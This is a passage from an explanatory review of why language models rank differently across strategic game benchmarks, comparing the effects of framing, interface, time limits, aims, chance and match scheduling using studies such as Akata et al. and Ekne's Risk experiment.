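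Some changes of story matter less. When Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues retold their public goods game as a project among "community members", a weaker cue than friendship, Llama-3.3-70B still contributed about 94% of its tokens. The share of o1-mini players contributing nothing fell from 69% to 46%, but o1-mini remained far less cooperative than Llama.

### Interface and time limits

If the interface causes differences between games, changing how a model sees or writes its moves should change its results. The order of the options can affect results in a coordination game, where two players succeed by choosing the same thing. Two copies of a model that always pick the first option will match every time if both see the same order, but only half the time if each sees two options in random order. In GT-HarmBench, shuffling the options lowered success by an average of 10.5 points, from about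 85%, but by only 3 to 6 points for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

Renaming moves seems to matter less. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models estimated their opponent's strategy about equally well whether the actions were labelled A and B or Z and Y, but they favoured the letter A when choosing an action.

The risk of an illegal or unreadable move also varies by game. In Rada and Lisý's tests against MCTS, GPT-OSS failed to give a valid move in 23 of 100 Tic-Tac-Toe games but in none of its Nim games. Output limits can cause a similar problem for reasoning models. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) warns that these models may use up their tokens on hidden reasoning without any visible sign, so a cut-off reply can look like poor strategy.

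Time limits should hurt models that are slow or that need many steps to carry out a plan. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, Ekne (2026) had four models play Risk, a board game of world conquest, with 90 seconds to plan each turn and 90 seconds to carry out the plan. In another set of games, the models only made the plans, and Gemini 3 Flash carried them all out.

| Company | Wins when the model did everything | Wins when the model only planned |
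|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI (GPT-5.1, then GPT-5.5) | 6 | 8 |
| Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | 4 | 10 |
| Moonshot (Kimi K2.6) | 2 | 6 |

Gemini won 20 of 32 games, but only 8 of 32 once all four players had the same help carrying out their plans. The drop is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.005), so much of Gemini's lead probably came from carrying out plans. Gemini also mentioned the victory condition in 58% of its plans, compared with at most 3% for the others, but this apparent strength in planning won it only a quarter of the games with equal help.

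The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of time, because Ekne never changed the timers and carrying out a turn also requires correct formatting and good tactical choices. A direct test would give the same models 30 seconds, 90 seconds and ten minutes. Thirty-two games are also too few for the second column to show that the four models plan equally well.

### Aims

A model that only tries to maximise its own points should do well in games that reward self-interest and badly in games where both players need to give way. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tested five models on the 144 types of two-player, two-choice game, with ten rounds per game. They divided each model's points by the most it could have earned if both players had always acted in its favour.

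GPT-4 scored 0.99 in games where the same outcome is best for both players, 0.87 in the Prisoner's Dilemma family and 0.80 in "biased" games, where the players want to match but prefer different options. These scores aren't fully comparable, because even excellent play in a biased game scores below 1. GPT-4 came first in all six families, but the order of the models below it changed. Claude 2 came last in games where both players wanted the same outcome but second in games where they had to settle for their second choice, while text-davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, did the reverse.

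In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earned 8 points per round if both cooperated and 5 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 10 and the other earned nothing. GPT-4 faced a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the remaining nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first round, so it earned 90 points over the last nine rounds, compared with the 72 it would have earned by cooperating. But its defections reduced the players' combined total for those rounds from a possible 144 to 90.

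The other game was the Battle of the Sexes, in which a couple wants to spend the evening together but one prefers football and the other ballet. If they choose the same activity, the one who prefers it earns 10 points and the other earns 7. Otherwise, neither earns any. The opponent alternated between the two activities, as people often do. GPT-4 chose its favourite every time and earned about 50 points in ten rounds, but it would have earned 85 by alternating in step with its opponent.

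Selfishness can't explain this second result, because alternating would have been better for GPT-4 too. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 could predict the alternation from the fifth round but didn't act on it. When they had it predict the opponent's move before choosing its own, it started to alternate. In an experiment where 195 people played with GPT-4, the same prompt improved coordination and scores in the Battle of the Sexes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it slightly increased cooperation but left people's scores about the same. Telling GPT-4 that the other player might make mistakes also made it more forgiving.

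Akata and colleagues changed the option order, the labels, the units and the cover story. GPT-4 remained unforgiving in almost every version and never learned to alternate, so framing and interface probably don't explain either pattern.

Newer models also differ in their aims, or at least in how far ahead they look. In *SODE* (2026), reasoning models often calculated the payoff of a single turn and defected, although cooperation would have earned them more over time. A prompt that emphasised the long run kept a reasoning model cooperating with generous opponents but had little effect on an ordinary model. In GT-HarmBench, GPT-5.2 chose the cooperative outcome more often than Gemini 3 Flash in the Prisoner's Dilemma (59% to 18%) but much less often in the Stag Hunt (31% to 85%). Gemini's choices fit a player that wants the highest payoff for itself and expects others to cooperate when it benefits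 them. GPT-5.2's low rate in the Stag Hunt looks more like caution, since a player who cooperates alone in that game gets the worst result.

### Chance, opponents and weights

Two models can rank differently in two games by chance, even if they are equally matched in both games to the same degree. Suppose model A has a 55% chance of beating model B in any match, and they play 50 matches of each game. In a given game, A will win more matches than B 72% of the time and fewer 20% of the time. The chance that A leads in one game and B in the other is 2 × 0.72 × 0.20, or about 28%. With 500 matches per game, that chance falls to about 2%.

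Rankings also depend on the opponent. In Rada and Lisý's Nim games, GPT-OSS won 84 of 100 against MCTS, and GPT-5 mini won 68. Against a perfect opponent, GPT-OSS won 47 and GPT-5 mini won 49. No model can win more than 50 of those games, because a perfect second player always wins. Six of the nine models reached that maximum, although their wins against MCTS ranged from 81 to 100.

A single rating can hide this kind of dependence completely. Imagine three players, each with a fixed way of playing:

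- A beats B 80% of the time.
- B beats C 80% of the time.
- C beats A 80% of the time.

If every pair plays 100 matches, all three get the same rating, as in rock, paper, scissors.

Now suppose A and C play only 20 matches, while the other pairs still play 100. A wins 84 of its 120 matches, B wins 100 of 200 and C wins 36 of 120. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these results puts A about 129 Elo points above B, and B 129 above C. The fitted ratings predict that A will beat C 81% of the time, but C beats A 80% of the time. The schedule alone has created a clear ranking, and a different schedule in another game could reverse it.

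The weight given to each game can also change which model has the higher overall score. In the invented table at the beginning, model A leads model B by 65% to 55% when the board game and the card game count equally. If the card game counts four times as much, B leads by 58% to 56%.

The unit of scoring also affects how models rank. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) ran a tournament of twelve models on 50 computer-generated card-betting games. Ranking the models by matches won instead of chips won changed the order somewhat, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Chance also affected the results, but after correcting for it, the variation specific to each pairing of model and game was still about a third as large as the variation in overall strength.

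### The causes compared

| Cause | Evidence that it reorders models | Size of the effect | Suites that control for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | Mixed: most models cope with disguises, but a few drop sharply | Flash Lite: 96% → 70% optimal moves in the story version, which is also harder to translate | gg-bench and GENSTRAT use new games; GameBench avoids games with strategy guides; GTBench doesn't control for it |
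| Framing | Strong in social dilemmas: three models reverse their order | GPT-4: 0% → 99% cooperation; Llama-3.3 in a community project: almost none | GT-HarmBench and TMGBench compare stories with bare payoffs |
| Interface | Moderate: option order affects some models more than others | 10.5 points on average in coordination games | GT-HarmBench shuffles options; GENSTRAT lists legal moves, and unreadable replies affect at most 0.33% of moves |
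| Time limits | Suggestive: Ekne changed who carried out the plans, not the time allowed | Not measured separately; Gemini's wins fell from 20 to 8 with shared execution | None of the suites here varies the limit |
| Aims | Good for GPT-4 in two games; less direct for newer models | Prisoner's Dilemma: 90 points instead of 72 for GPT-4, but 90 instead of 144 for the pair | GENSTRAT uses only zero-sum games; TMGBench states each player's aim |
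| Chance | Certain, by calculation | 28% risk of a false reversal with 50 matches in each of two games | Game Arena and GENSTRAT use many matches, and swap seats in their card games |
| Opponents and weights | Certain, by calculation, and visible in Nim | Invented circle: a gap of 257 Elo points from the schedule alone | Game Arena weights games equally and tests other weightings; GENSTRAT compares chips with wins |
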